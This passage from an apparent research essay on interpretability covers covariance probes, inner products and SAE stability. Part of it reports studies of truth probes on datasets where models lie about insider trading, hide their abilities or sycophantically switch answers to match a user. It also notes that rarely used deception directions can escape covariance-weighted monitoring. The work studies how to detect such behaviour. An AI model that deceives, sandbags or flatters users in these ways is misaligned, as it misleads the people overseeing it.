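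These numbers don't show exactly how much each order contributes, because removing a direction deletes everything along it, not only the difference in variance. The neural network also sometimes failed to learn. For gender in Gemma 3 12B, its accuracy rose from 53.9% to 60.6% after the second removal, even though deleting directions can't add information. Some of the accuracies after equalising means are therefore probably too low.

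### Two sequences with the same mean

The loss is more severe when a probe has to classify a whole sequence. Goodfire illustrates this with proteins that bind to RNA only where a particular sequence motif lies inside an unpaired loop. Let dimension 1 of the activations detect the motif and dimension 2 the loop. Sequence A has two tokens with activations (1, 1) and (0, 0), and sequence B has two with (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both sequences contain a motif and a loop, but the protein can bind only to A, where the two coincide.

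Mean pooling, the standard way of summarising a sequence, averages the activations over tokens. It gives (0.5, 0.5) for both sequences, so no classifier can then tell them apart, however large it is. The second moments are

[[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] for A and [[0.5, 0], [0, 0.5]] for B.

The off-diagonal entry is 0.5 in A, where one of the two tokens has both features, and 0 in B, even though the two sequences have equal means. Centring changes the entries to 0.25 and −0.25, so the covariance also distinguishes the sequences.

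### The covariance probe

A full second moment is too large to be a practical input for a classifier, so Goodfire's covariance probe computes a compressed version,

M = (XL)ᵀ(XR)/T,

where X has one row for each of the T tokens, and L and R are learned matrices with k columns each. Every column of L or R is a direction. Entry (i, j) of M is the average over tokens of the reading along the i-th direction in L times the reading along the j-th direction in R. In the RNA example, one direction in each matrix is enough. With (1, 0) in L and (0, 1) in R, M is a single number, 0.5 for A and 0 for B.

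A linear classifier then takes the k² entries of M as input. Researchers can train L and R together with this classifier, so that the probe keeps the pairs of directions most useful for the task, or without labels, by making LMRᵀ as close as possible to the full second moment.

If the classifier has weights W, its score (apart from a constant) is the average over tokens of xᵀ(LWRᵀ)x. So a covariance probe applies the same quadratic function to every token and averages the results. It doesn't compare tokens with one another, though the word "relational" might suggest that it does. Someone who prefers individual directions as explanations could reasonably describe the probe as a weighted list of pairs of directions that are active together.

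Like the full second moment, M ignores token order, so a loop one token after the motif contributes the same as a loop a thousand tokens away, unless the model has already encoded the distance in the activations. M also misses some combinations of three or more features. Consider two sequences of four tokens:

- (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)
- (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 0)

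Two sets of tokens with three features, each on its own dimension, can have the same mean and second moment even if only one set has a token with all three features. Telling the sets apart requires a third-order statistic, such as the average product of the three dimensions.

### Textures, genomes and forecasts

Image researchers used the same statistic well before anyone applied it to language models. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge ran a photograph of a texture through an image-recognition network. At several layers, they multiplied each pair of feature channels and summed the products over all positions in the image. They called the result a Gram matrix, although it compares channels, not inputs. They then adjusted an image of random noise until its Gram matrices matched those of the photograph. The new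 image looked like the same material with its parts rearranged, as one would expect from a statistic that keeps local combinations of features and discards their position.

Goodfire tested covariance pooling on NTv3, a model trained on DNA. Covariance pooling improved R² by 52.9% over mean pooling in predicting 39 kinds of genomic measurement, such as how accessible a stretch of DNA is to proteins. It also improved the area under the curve by 8.4% in predicting 763 labels for the functions of genes. Goodfire describes both tests as small-scale checks. These gains are relative, so 52.9% could mean an increase in R² from 0.10 to 0.15 or from 0.50 to 0.76, which would have different practical value.

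Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* applies a covariance probe on a larger scale, using Evo 2, another DNA model. The probe predicted which of 839,000 single-letter genetic variants cause disease, with an AUROC of 0.997. It also reached 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which were absent from its training data. The announcement compares the probe with other prediction tools but not with mean pooling on the same activations, so it does not show how much of the probe's success depends on the covariance.

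Sarfati and colleagues made a more direct comparison of mean pooling, covariance pooling and attention pooling, which averages the tokens using learned weights. They tested these methods in probes that use a language model's activations while it reasons to predict whether its forecast of a real event will turn out to be right.

Probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained for forecasting, were tested at every layer and at seven stopping points in the text. Covariance pooling ranked right forecasts above wrong ones at least as well as attention pooling did, and its probabilities were much better calibrated. The chosen covariance probe had an AUROC of 0.756, compared with 0.758 for the confidence the model stated in its answer. The probe was better calibrated than the stated confidence, with an expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency)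 of 0.044 compared with 0.093.

Covariance pooling was not the best method on every model. On GLM-4.7-Flash, its AUROC of 0.790 was the highest, but Sarfati and colleagues presented a mean-pooling probe with an AUROC of 0.768 as the practical choice. On the larger GLM-4.5-Air, they selected an attention probe with an AUROC of 0.783. In a separate test on mathematics problems, the selected probes used only the last token before the answer.

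The calibration result is useful to anyone who needs trustworthy probabilities, but it is weak evidence that covariance contains extra information, because simply rescaling a probe's scores can also improve calibration. The AUROC gains are better evidence, but they were small.

### Other ways to recover the conjunction

The network can compute a conjunction in a single neuron, whose average then preserves it. A neuron like the one that detected French questions in the toy matrix outputs 1 and 0 on the tokens of sequence A, and 0 on both tokens of B. Its averages are 0.5 and 0, so a linear probe with mean pooling can distinguish the sequences one layer later. A covariance probe has a clear advantage only when no later layer computes the conjunction or when the researcher has to use a layer before the conjunction is computed.

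Goodfire points out that the network's own signal may be too general. If the signal shows only that some binding site is broken, averaging over the sequence leaves it unclear which motif or loop is responsible. The network also can't have a separate neuron for each of the millions of pairs of dimensions. A second moment covers every pair, including those the network never uses, which helps with detection but makes it harder to explain what the network does.

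Changing the pooling can also recover the conjunction from a single direction. Along the direction (1, 1), the highest reading of any token is 2 in sequence A and 1 in sequence B, so taking the maximum instead of the average separates them. Attention pooling also separates them. It weights each token by the exponential of its reading along a learned direction q, then normalizes the weights to sum to 1. With q = (1, 1), the weighted average is about (0.88, 0.88) for A and (0.5, 0.5) for B.

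Attention pooling is closely related to covariance. If the activations of a long sequence follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, their attention-weighted average approaches μ + Σq, where q is the probe's learned direction. The output of an attention probe therefore depends on the covariance along q, even though it is an average of activations. This could help explain why attention and covariance probes ranked forecasts about equally well, although real activations are not exactly Gaussian.

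The attention layers inside a language model use the same kind of weighting. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) derives what one attention head outputs in a long context when the tokens follow a Gaussian-like distribution. Up to a positive factor, the output is

Θ_V Σ Θ_Kᵀ Θ_Q xₜ,

where xₜ is the activation of the current token, Σ is the covariance of the tokens, and the three Θ matrices are the head's weights. The head thus converts a second-order statistic of the context into a vector at one token, where a linear probe may be able to read it. The paper's experiment on this formula uses artificial tokens and a head with random weights, so it doesn't establish how much trained models depend on the effect.

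Second-order statistics therefore keep information that the mean of the same activations loses, but other methods can keep it too. A probe can separate A from B only if it applies a nonlinear step before or during the averaging. That step can be multiplying pairs of readings, or it can be a neuron, a maximum or a set of attention weights.

### More information or more parameters?

A covariance probe is much larger than a linear probe. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe with mean pooling has 4,096 weights. A covariance probe with k = 64, the value Sarfati and colleagues used for Eternis-Forecaster, has about 528,000, or 129 times as many. They report no control of the same size, so some of the difference in performance between the probes could come from the covariance probe's greater flexibility.

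Two controls would help in evaluating covariance probes. The first is a neural network of similar size that takes only the mean as input. If a covariance probe beats it, the extra information must come from outside the mean. The second is a set of ordinary neurons applied to each token and then averaged. A covariance probe would also have to beat this control to show that products of readings are especially useful. The same controls matter for covariance probes meant to detect deception.

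Attention pooling is more flexible than mean pooling but can do worse. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compares the two in safety probes that take as input each activation's angular distances from 600 reference points. The attention probes did consistently worse when one label was much more common than the other. Balancing the labels helped substantially, but attention pooling remained worse on longer responses. The two methods were about equal on ordinary activations, so the problem lay in training the attention probe on these distances.

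Research on probing network weights provides the missing size control, though for a different kind of data. The Model Jungle benchmark contains image-recognition models, each fine-tuned on 50 of the 100 categories in a standard dataset. The task is to predict which 50 from the weights of a single layer. A first-order probe multiplies the weight matrix W by learned vectors U and passes WU to a classifier. A second-order probe uses a Gram matrix of the weights, for example by computing WᵀWU.

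*What Linear Probes Miss* (Heo, Seo and Yoo, 2026) proves that second-order probes can separate weight matrices for which a first-order probe gives identical results. For example, let W₁ be the single row (1, 0) and W₂ the row (1, 1), and use one probe vector, u = (1, 0). The first-order result, Wu, is 1 for both matrices, while the second-order result, WᵀWu, is (1, 0) for W₁ and (1, 1) for W₂. However, a first-order probe could also separate them with a second vector, (0, 1). The theorem applies when there are too few probe vectors, and doesn't identify information that only the Gram matrix WᵀW contains. WᵀW contains less information than W, since W and −W give the same result. Mean pooling over tokens, by contrast, loses information that no number of linear measurements of the mean can recover.

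In Heo and colleagues' experiments, second-order probes alone beat first-order probes on two of the four model types and did worse on the other two. Combining both kinds of probes worked best on all four. On ResNet models, the combination reached 92.2%, compared with 87.2% for an earlier first-order method with four times its usual number of probes. But first-order probes applied to both the rows and the columns of the weight matrix reached 91.2%, so most of that improvement didn't require a Gram matrix.

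In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) then tested whether adding third- and fourth-order terms to the combined probe helps. They compared each version with a control of matching capacity.

| Probe | ResNet | SupViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second order | 91.1% | 92.4% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
| With third order added | 93.7% | 92.8% | 81.1% | 77.2% |
| Control of matching capacity | 92.4% | 92.8% | 81.5% | 78.6% |
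| With third and fourth order added | 93.5% | 92.8% | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Control of matching capacity | 92.2% | 93.2% | 82.0% | 78.7% |

The higher-order terms clearly beat their controls only on ResNet, and they did worse than the controls on MAE and DINO. Without the controls, the third-order terms would have appeared to help on SupViT too, but extra capacity produced the same gain. A statistic that can distinguish more cases in principle may not help a probe of limited size trained on limited data.

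Shin and colleagues found that a simpler change improved accuracy more than adding higher-order terms did on three of the four model types. Models fine-tuned from the same original share most of their weights, so the researchers subtracted the original's contribution before applying the first- and second-order probes. Accuracy rose from 91.1% to 96.8% on ResNet, from 92.4% to 95.9% on SupViT and from 81.2% to 83.8% on MAE, but stayed at 77.9% on DINO.

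## Whether a direction has meaning apart from the data's covariance

When two research groups each find an "honesty" direction in a model, they usually check whether it is the same one by computing the cosine between the two vectors. This should be enough if directions are units in their own right. But the cosine also depends on how we measure angles in activation space, and the most useful way of measuring them involves the covariance of the data.

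### Cosines depend on an inner product

Doubling one dimension of the toy matrix changed some of the cosines between inputs, even though the next layer could compensate by halving its weights on that dimension. More generally, for any invertible matrix D, replacing each activation h with Dh and the next layer's weights W with WD⁻¹ preserves the output, but the inner product of two activations u and v becomes uᵀDᵀDv. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, calls this a gauge freedom, the physicists' term for a change of description that makes no physical difference.

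Cain inserted such maps into two small trained image classifiers. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two inputs' activations changed by an average of 0.13 in a network that classifies handwritten digits and 0.05 in one that classifies photographs. In both, an input kept only about eight of its ten nearest neighbours.

Probes and steering vectors also transform differently under the change. A difference between class means is a displacement between activations, so it changes as they do, from v to Dv. A probe w must still give the same scores, so it becomes (Dᵀ)⁻¹w. In the toy matrix, the vector (1, 1) could serve as both displacement and probe, with a cosine of 1 between them. After we double dimension 1, the displacement is (2, 1) and the probe is (0.5, 1). Their inner product is still 2, but their cosine falls to 0.8. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation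 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that researchers routinely compare probes with steering vectors by cosine, or steer with probe weights, and that both practices assume a particular inner product.

How much this matters depends on where in the model one looks. In an attention head, a query q and a key k affect the output only through qᵀk, so stretching every query and shrinking every key to match changes nothing. Cosines between keys are therefore not a property of what the model computes. A method called KeyDiff saves memory by discarding keys that point in similar directions, and Yao and colleagues note that it could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function. They suggest measuring the distance between two keys by how much swapping them would change the attention scores:

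d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ E[qqᵀ] (k₁ − k₂).

The matrix in the middle is the second moment of the queries. It changes with the keys so that the distance stays the same in every version of the model.

The exchange between queries and keys does not affect the residual stream. Most language models also divide each activation by its overall size before a layer reads it. Only rotations and uniform rescaling preserve relative sizes, so adjusting the weights can't in general compensate for an arbitrary stretch. Ordinary cosines are therefore easier to defend in the residual stream than in Cain's classifiers.

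The gauge argument doesn't favour similarity tables over directions either, since stretching also changes linear CKA. The properties that all invertible maps preserve are coarser, such as whether a concept has a linear readout. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a related theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output distribution or in none. The model's behaviour could then determine whether a concept has a direction, even if it doesn't determine the angle between that direction and another one.

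### The causal inner product

If training doesn't determine an inner product, researchers can look for one that respects meaning. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, do this for a model's last step, which turns a context vector λ into probabilities for the next word. Each word y has a vector γ(y) and a probability proportional to exp(λᵀγ(y)). Multiplying all the word vectors by an invertible matrix A and all the context vectors by (Aᵀ)⁻¹ leaves these probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged.

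Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed, as gender and language can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of all such pairs perpendicular. A two-dimensional example shows what this achieves. Let the four word vectors be

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king (0, 0) | queen (1, 0) |
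| French | roi (1, 1) | reine (2, 1) |

The direction from male to female is (1, 0) and the direction from English to French is (1, 1), so their ordinary cosine is 0.71. Adding (1, 0) to the context vector makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", but it also makes "roi" more likely by the same factor. To change gender alone, we have to add a multiple of (1, −1).

The covariance of the four word vectors is [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]], and its inverse is M = [[4, −4], [−4, 8]]. If we define the inner product of u and v as uᵀMv, the gender and language directions have an inner product of 0. Multiplying the gender direction by M gives (4, −4), which is the steering direction we needed. Park and colleagues prove that a causal inner product converts the vector that measures a concept into the vector that changes it, if there are enough separable concepts to span the space. On this account,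 a second-order statistic connects the two main uses of a direction.

The choice M = Cov(γ)⁻¹ depends on the assumption that a random word's value on one concept is independent of its value on a separable one. Even with that assumption, the choice isn't unique. Making d directions perpendicular imposes d(d − 1)/2 constraints, but an inner product has d(d + 1)/2 free parameters, so d remain undetermined. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for setting these and choose the simplest option. The definition also needs pairs of opposites. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that it doesn't extend naturally to features like the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no obvious counterpart.

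The evidence that this inner product reflects meaning is also disputed. According to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, finding perpendicular concepts, as this line of work does, is trivial in high-dimensional spaces, and concepts come out perpendicular even where they should not. In 4,096 dimensions, as in the model Park and colleagues studied, two random vectors typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Whitening, which rescales the data so that its covariance is the identity, removes shared structure that might have kept the concept directions further from perpendicular. Finding that "French" and "female" are perpendicular after whitening is therefore weak evidence unless unrelated or nonsensical pairs are noticeably further from perpendicular.

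### Probing five kinds of truth

The causal inner product uses one matrix for the whole model, computed from its vocabulary. Another approach computes the covariance from the activations on a particular task and has produced a much more testable result. The result concerns whether language models have one direction for truth or many. Earlier studies had found that truth probes transfer well to new topics in some cases and fail in others.

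In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues tested this with ten datasets. Five contain true and false statements, each of a different type: definitional ("a triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The ethical set has 4,000 items and the other four have about 1,200 each. Three more datasets come from earlier work in which models lie about insider trading, hide their abilities or lie while playing a role.

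The last two datasets separate lying from producing false text. For sycophantic lying, the researchers first asked Llama 3.3 70B multiple-choice science questions to get its own answers. They then repeated each question with a biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. The model switched from its own answer to the expert's 8.5% of the time, and these cases count as lies. In the honest comparison cases, the expert favours the model's original answer. For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement violates the request and counts as the lie.

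The probes were logistic regressions on activations from a middle layer, averaged over the response tokens. Each had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes for the five types of truth also transferred well to one another. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. But these probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, which is close to chance. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. A score so far below 0.5 means that the probe ranked the statements backwards, as one would expect if it had learned to classify true statements as lies.

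The failure on sycophancy may occur because the model isn't lying in the ordinary sense. It may have changed its mind, as a person might when deferring to a physics professor. The sycophancy probe's success on its own data doesn't rule this out, because that probe could be detecting disagreement between the user and the model. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, but a user can also talk a model out of a correct answer.

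A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best individual probe. So a shared direction can exist even when probes transfer poorly from one domain to another. Ying and colleagues conclude that truth directions form a spectrum, from general ones to ones that work in a single domain. They found five mutually perpendicular directions that each worked across all domains. After removing these and others shared by several domains, they found directions that predicted truth accurately in one domain and hardly at all in the others.

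A joint probe can also succeed without the model having any general concept of truth. If one domain marks truth along dimension 1 and another along dimension 2, the direction (1, 1) will work in both as long as each domain's unused dimension varies little. Steering experiments on a smaller Llama model are consistent with this. Adding domain-specific directions raised the log-probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones by 0.05 on average, while adding the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, and the test used only factual questions, which may have favoured the specific directions. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general directions may be combinations of specific ones that the model actually uses.

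Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, seems to have moved sycophancy away from other kinds of untruth. Probes trained on four of the five types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Their directions were also more similar to the sycophancy probe's in the base models. Ying and colleagues propose this as a possible reason why chat models are more sycophantic, but a correlation between geometry and behaviour can't establish that. In two Qwen models, the probe directions shifted only when the researchers penalised large probe weights much more heavily. A probe's direction therefore depends partly on the fitting method, which makes comparisons between single directions harder to interpret.

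### Comparing probes by their scores

Most of the truth probes had an ordinary cosine near zero with one another, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. Ying and colleagues instead used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv),

where u and v are two probe directions and Σ is the covariance of the data on which they are to be tested. They compared the probe under test with a reference probe trained on the target domain. A straight-line fit to this similarity explained 98% of the variance in AUROC across pairs of domains (R² = 0.98), while a fit to the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

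Since uᵀΣv is the covariance between the two probes' scores, the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between those scores. It isn't subject to gauge freedom, because a change of coordinates that preserves both probes' scores also preserves their correlation.

The two cosines can differ greatly. Suppose the data have a variance of 1 on dimension 1 and 0.01 on dimension 2, and the two dimensions are uncorrelated. The probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, so they look nearly opposite. But their scores have a correlation of 0.6, because dimension 2 hardly varies. The truth activations are an extreme case, because they have 8,192 dimensions but vary substantially along fewer than 200 directions. A probe's weights along the remaining directions can be almost arbitrary.

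In a follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying and colleagues repeated the comparison on other models and topics. The table gives R² for three measures. The middle one uses each dimension's variance but ignores covariances between dimensions.

| Data | Mahalanobis cosine | Variances only | Ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, Llama 70B | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
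| Gender, Llama 70B | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Language benchmarks, Llama 70B | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Truth, Llama 8B | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Truth, Qwen 7B | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Reweighting the dimensions one at a time hardly helps, so nearly all of the improvement comes from how dimensions vary together.

### Why the relation is nearly a straight line

The follow-up also derives the relation. Suppose the target data contain equal numbers of true and false statements, whose mean activations differ by δ, and let Σ_w be the average covariance within the two classes. A probe w separates the class means by wᵀδ. Dividing by the typical spread of its scores within a class gives its signal-to-noise ratio,

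s = wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣ_w w).

If the scores in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the gap between a random true statement's score and a random false one's is also Gaussian, with mean wᵀδ and variance 2wᵀΣ_w w. The AUROC is the chance that this gap is positive:

AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

For the similarity, take as the reference the direction that separates the classes best, r = Σ_w⁻¹δ, and let z be its signal-to-noise ratio, so that z² = δᵀΣ_w⁻¹δ. Scale w so that wᵀΣ_w w = 1, which makes wᵀδ equal to s. The total covariance is Σ = Σ_w + ¼δδᵀ, and the three parts of the formula become

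wᵀΣr = s(1 + z²/4), wᵀΣw = 1 + s²/4, rᵀΣr = z²(1 + z²/4).

The similarity is then

(s/z) √((1 + z²/4)/(1 + s²/4)),

which approaches s/√(4 + s²) as z grows. Both AUROC and similarity thus depend only on s when the classes are well separated. Both curves are S-shaped and flatten as s increases, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. Its slope at the centre is 1/√π, or about 0.56.

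| s | Similarity | AUROC | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The derivation helps explain the R² of 0.98. When the classes are very well separated, the reference probe's scores are almost the same as the labels, and s/√(4 + s²) is the standard formula for the correlation between a score and a two-valued label. The follow-up experiments therefore show that if a probe's scores correlate with the labels on one half of the target data, the probe will rank the other half well.

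In the main truth experiment, z was between 88 and 478. The separation is probably this large because the probe was fit in 8,192 dimensions to as few as several hundred examples, and a probe with that much freedom can separate almost any training set.

Ying and colleagues identify four conditions under which the straight line breaks down. They tested the first two on real activations and the others on simulated data:

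| Condition | What changes | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Using the covariance within classes instead of the total | similarity becomes s/z, which doesn't flatten | 0.83 |
| Using a difference in means as the reference | the reference no longer separates the classes best | 0.79 |
| Poorly separated classes | each task has its own slope | 0.67 |
| Classes of unequal size | the slope depends on how rare the smaller class is | 0.84 |

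The second condition excludes the kind of vector used in the refusal experiments. The last condition would matter for monitoring deception, which is presumably rare in ordinary use.

A more basic limit is that computing the reference probe requires labelled examples from the target domain, and anyone who has those can measure a probe's AUROC directly. The similarity is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it, because it shows that two probes with very different weights can be nearly the same detector.

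This result supports part of the relational view, because comparing two directions as detectors requires knowing how the data vary. But the comparison is still between single directions, and the result doesn't show that covariances would make better detectors.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

Probes are trained on labels, which specify what each probe should detect. An SAE has no labels, and the case that it has found the model's features is stronger if the same ones appear again when training is repeated. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. With dictionaries of 131,000 entries, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. The newer SAE design, which keeps a fixed number of the largest entries, was less stable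 than the older one, which penalizes activity. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of activation space but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Some of the instability may be harmless. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each entry was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable entries accounted for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable entries had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Their directions varied between runs but stayed within subspaces that the runs shared. We would expect this if several sets of axes describe the same region equally well, for instance when an SAE tiles a curve and can put the boundaries between tiles in different places.

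A stable dictionary can still contain wrong directions. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows in toy models that when an SAE is too small, correlations between features pull the learned directions away from the true ones. Suppose an SAE has one entry, active at level 1 whenever feature 1 is present, and feature 2 accompanies feature 1 a fifth of the time. If the entry points exactly along feature 1, the average squared error on feature 2 is 0.2. If it also has a component of 0.2 along feature 2, the error falls to 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. The SAE therefore reconstructs the data better with a slightly wrong direction. In the paper's toy model, an SAE with enough entries for every feature learned the correct directions despite the correlation. A stronger penalty on activity could also prevent the error when the correlation was weak.

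The number of entries an SAE uses at once also affects the directions it learns. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data in which an average of 11 correlated features were active at once. An SAE with 11 active entries learned the true features exactly, but SAEs with 5 or 18 mixed them together. In a smaller example, using 1.8 active entries instead of the correct 2 distorted the directions. Each direction included a positive component of the features that tended to occur with its own feature and a negative component of those that tended to be absent when it was present. Nobody knows the correct number for a language model, so the directions in a published dictionary may partly reflect which features occur together, to an unknown extent.

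The design of the SAE also affects the angles between its entries. Costa and Tolooshams show that when an SAE must use the same vectors for encoding and decoding, with no other adjustments available, training pushes the directions of co-active entries towards perpendicular. Designs with more freedom leave more overlap. Two entries may therefore look unrelated by cosine only because of the SAE's design.

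### Testing for atomic features

Defenders of individual features can reply that unstable dictionaries are incomplete samples of a real list of features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is an exact sum of at most K feature directions from a list of M. They also assume the directions are distinct enough that the activation determines which ones are present and how strongly. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary of the same size can reproduce the activations with K or fewer features per input, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least 2K.

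The toy matrix is ambiguous partly because it has only three inputs, which fit either the two-feature reading or the one with a separate "French question" direction. If other inputs combined "French" and "question" in many different proportions, a single third direction could no longer replace the pair, and describing each input with a single entry would take a new entry for each proportion. It is less clear whether real text is varied enough for the theorem, because the proof requires every possible combination of K features to occur.

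A real SAE is too small to contain every feature, so Peng and colleagues also prove that smaller dictionaries should recover the most common ones first, provided that the SAE allows a suitable number of active entries. This leads to predictions that they tested on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 entries:

- Common features should persist in larger SAEs. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes.
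- SAEs trained on different texts should share features that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% matched across pairs drawn from five collections of text.
- Broad features that split into narrower ones should return once the SAE is large enough for both. Peng and colleagues observed this in some cases, and SAEs of the two largest sizes were best at recovering every level of three hierarchies, including geography and biological species.

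These results don't contradict the 30% overlap found by Paulo and Belrose. Paulo and Belrose measured agreement across an entire large dictionary, which contains many rare features, while the 70% figure covers only features common enough to appear in a small one. The findings of Gerasimov and colleagues also support this explanation. However, under the theory, any missing match could be explained by a feature being less common in one dataset, so a low figure would not clearly refute it. The tests also used embedding models, so the results may not apply to the layers of a chat model.

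Another way to check individual features is to test which have a real statistical connection to a given label. Among thousands of features, many will correlate with the label by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls for this with "knockoffs", synthetic copies of each feature that have the same correlations with the other features but no further connection to the label. A classifier then receives both the features and their copies, and a feature counts as a discovery only if its weight exceeds its copy's by at least a threshold, chosen to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%.

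Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active entries of an SAE on a very small language model, with the sentiment of film reviews as the label. The method selected 129. Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but an entry for dates or place names could be real and unrelated to sentiment. Selection shows that an entry is associated with the label, not that the model uses it. The guarantee also assumes that the method models the entries' activity levels correctly, but the method approximates them with a Gaussian distribution even though SAE activity is never negative and mostly zero. The method builds the copies from the entries' covariance, so even this test of single features depends on a second-order statistic.

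### Are second-order measures truer or only coarser?

Covariances and subspaces are more stable than SAE features, but that alone doesn't make them better units, because part of the stability is automatic. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features, whereas XᵀX involves no training and so can't vary with a random seed. XᵀX is also the same for both readings of the toy matrix, but only because it omits what distinguishes them. The number of dimensions would be even more stable, but we could learn almost nothing from it about what a model represents.

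Changing the data gives a fairer comparison, and the covariance does worse on it. Peng and colleagues ran their test across different texts, using the covariance's leading eigenvectors as a baseline. In most cases, none of the eigenvectors matched, and at best 15% did, compared with at least 26% of SAE features. The test compares individual eigenvectors, so the subspaces they span may agree better. Still, the result suggests that sparsity identifies something about the model that persists when the topic changes, while the covariance partly describes the texts. Yao and colleagues argue more generally that geometry found in one trained network must be stable across seeds and training runs before it can be attributed to more than that network. The same requirement applies to similarity tables.

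A coarser measure is an improvement if the details it drops don't matter to the question. The Mahalanobis cosine meets this standard for comparing probes, because weights on dimensions that don't vary can't change any input's score relative to the others. The subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found nearly meet it for reconstruction, because the unstable directions within them have little effect on the result. But an average over ordinary text gives little weight to anything rare. If a model uses a direction only when it deceives someone, activations on everyday conversations will barely vary along that direction, so it will count for almost nothing in a measure weighted by their covariance.

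## Whether similar geometry means similar mechanism or behaviour

RSA and CKA scores also depend mainly on whatever varies most across the chosen inputs. This is a problem mainly because researchers often use the scores for more than describing how two networks arrange those inputs. They infer that networks with a high score work in the same way or will behave alike, and that networks with a low score won't. Small counterexamples show that both inferences can fail, but the evidence on how often they fail in real networks is mixed.

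### One input can decide the score

Suppose two networks each have a single dimension. On four inputs, the first network has activations 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the second has 1, −1, 1 and −1. The two lists are uncorrelated. Now add a fifth input whose activation is t in both networks. With one dimension each, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the lists. After centring, the products add up to 0.8t² and the squares in each list add up to 4 + 0.8t², so

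CKA = (0.8t² / (4 + 0.8t²))² = (t² / (5 + t²))².

| Position of the fifth input (t) | Linear CKA | RSA (squared distances) | RSA (ranks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.36 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.71 |

The networks still differ completely on the first four inputs. Using ranks limits this problem, because the largest distance keeps the same rank however large it gets.

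This also happens in practice. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, cite earlier work that traced the high CKA between late layers of very large networks to a few dominant data points. They also prove what happens when an outlier is present in only one of the two representations. Take a copy of a centred representation and move some of its points a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between original and copy approaches

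(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (‖m‖² / E‖x‖²) · √D,

where ρ is the share of points that stay in place, m is their mean activation, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of an activation, and D is the effective number of dimensions. For a single outlier, ρ is 1/n, because after centring it makes no difference whether one point moves away from the rest or the rest move away from it. With 10,000 inputs, 100 effective dimensions and an outlier that started at a typical length, the limit is 10/9,999, or about 0.001.

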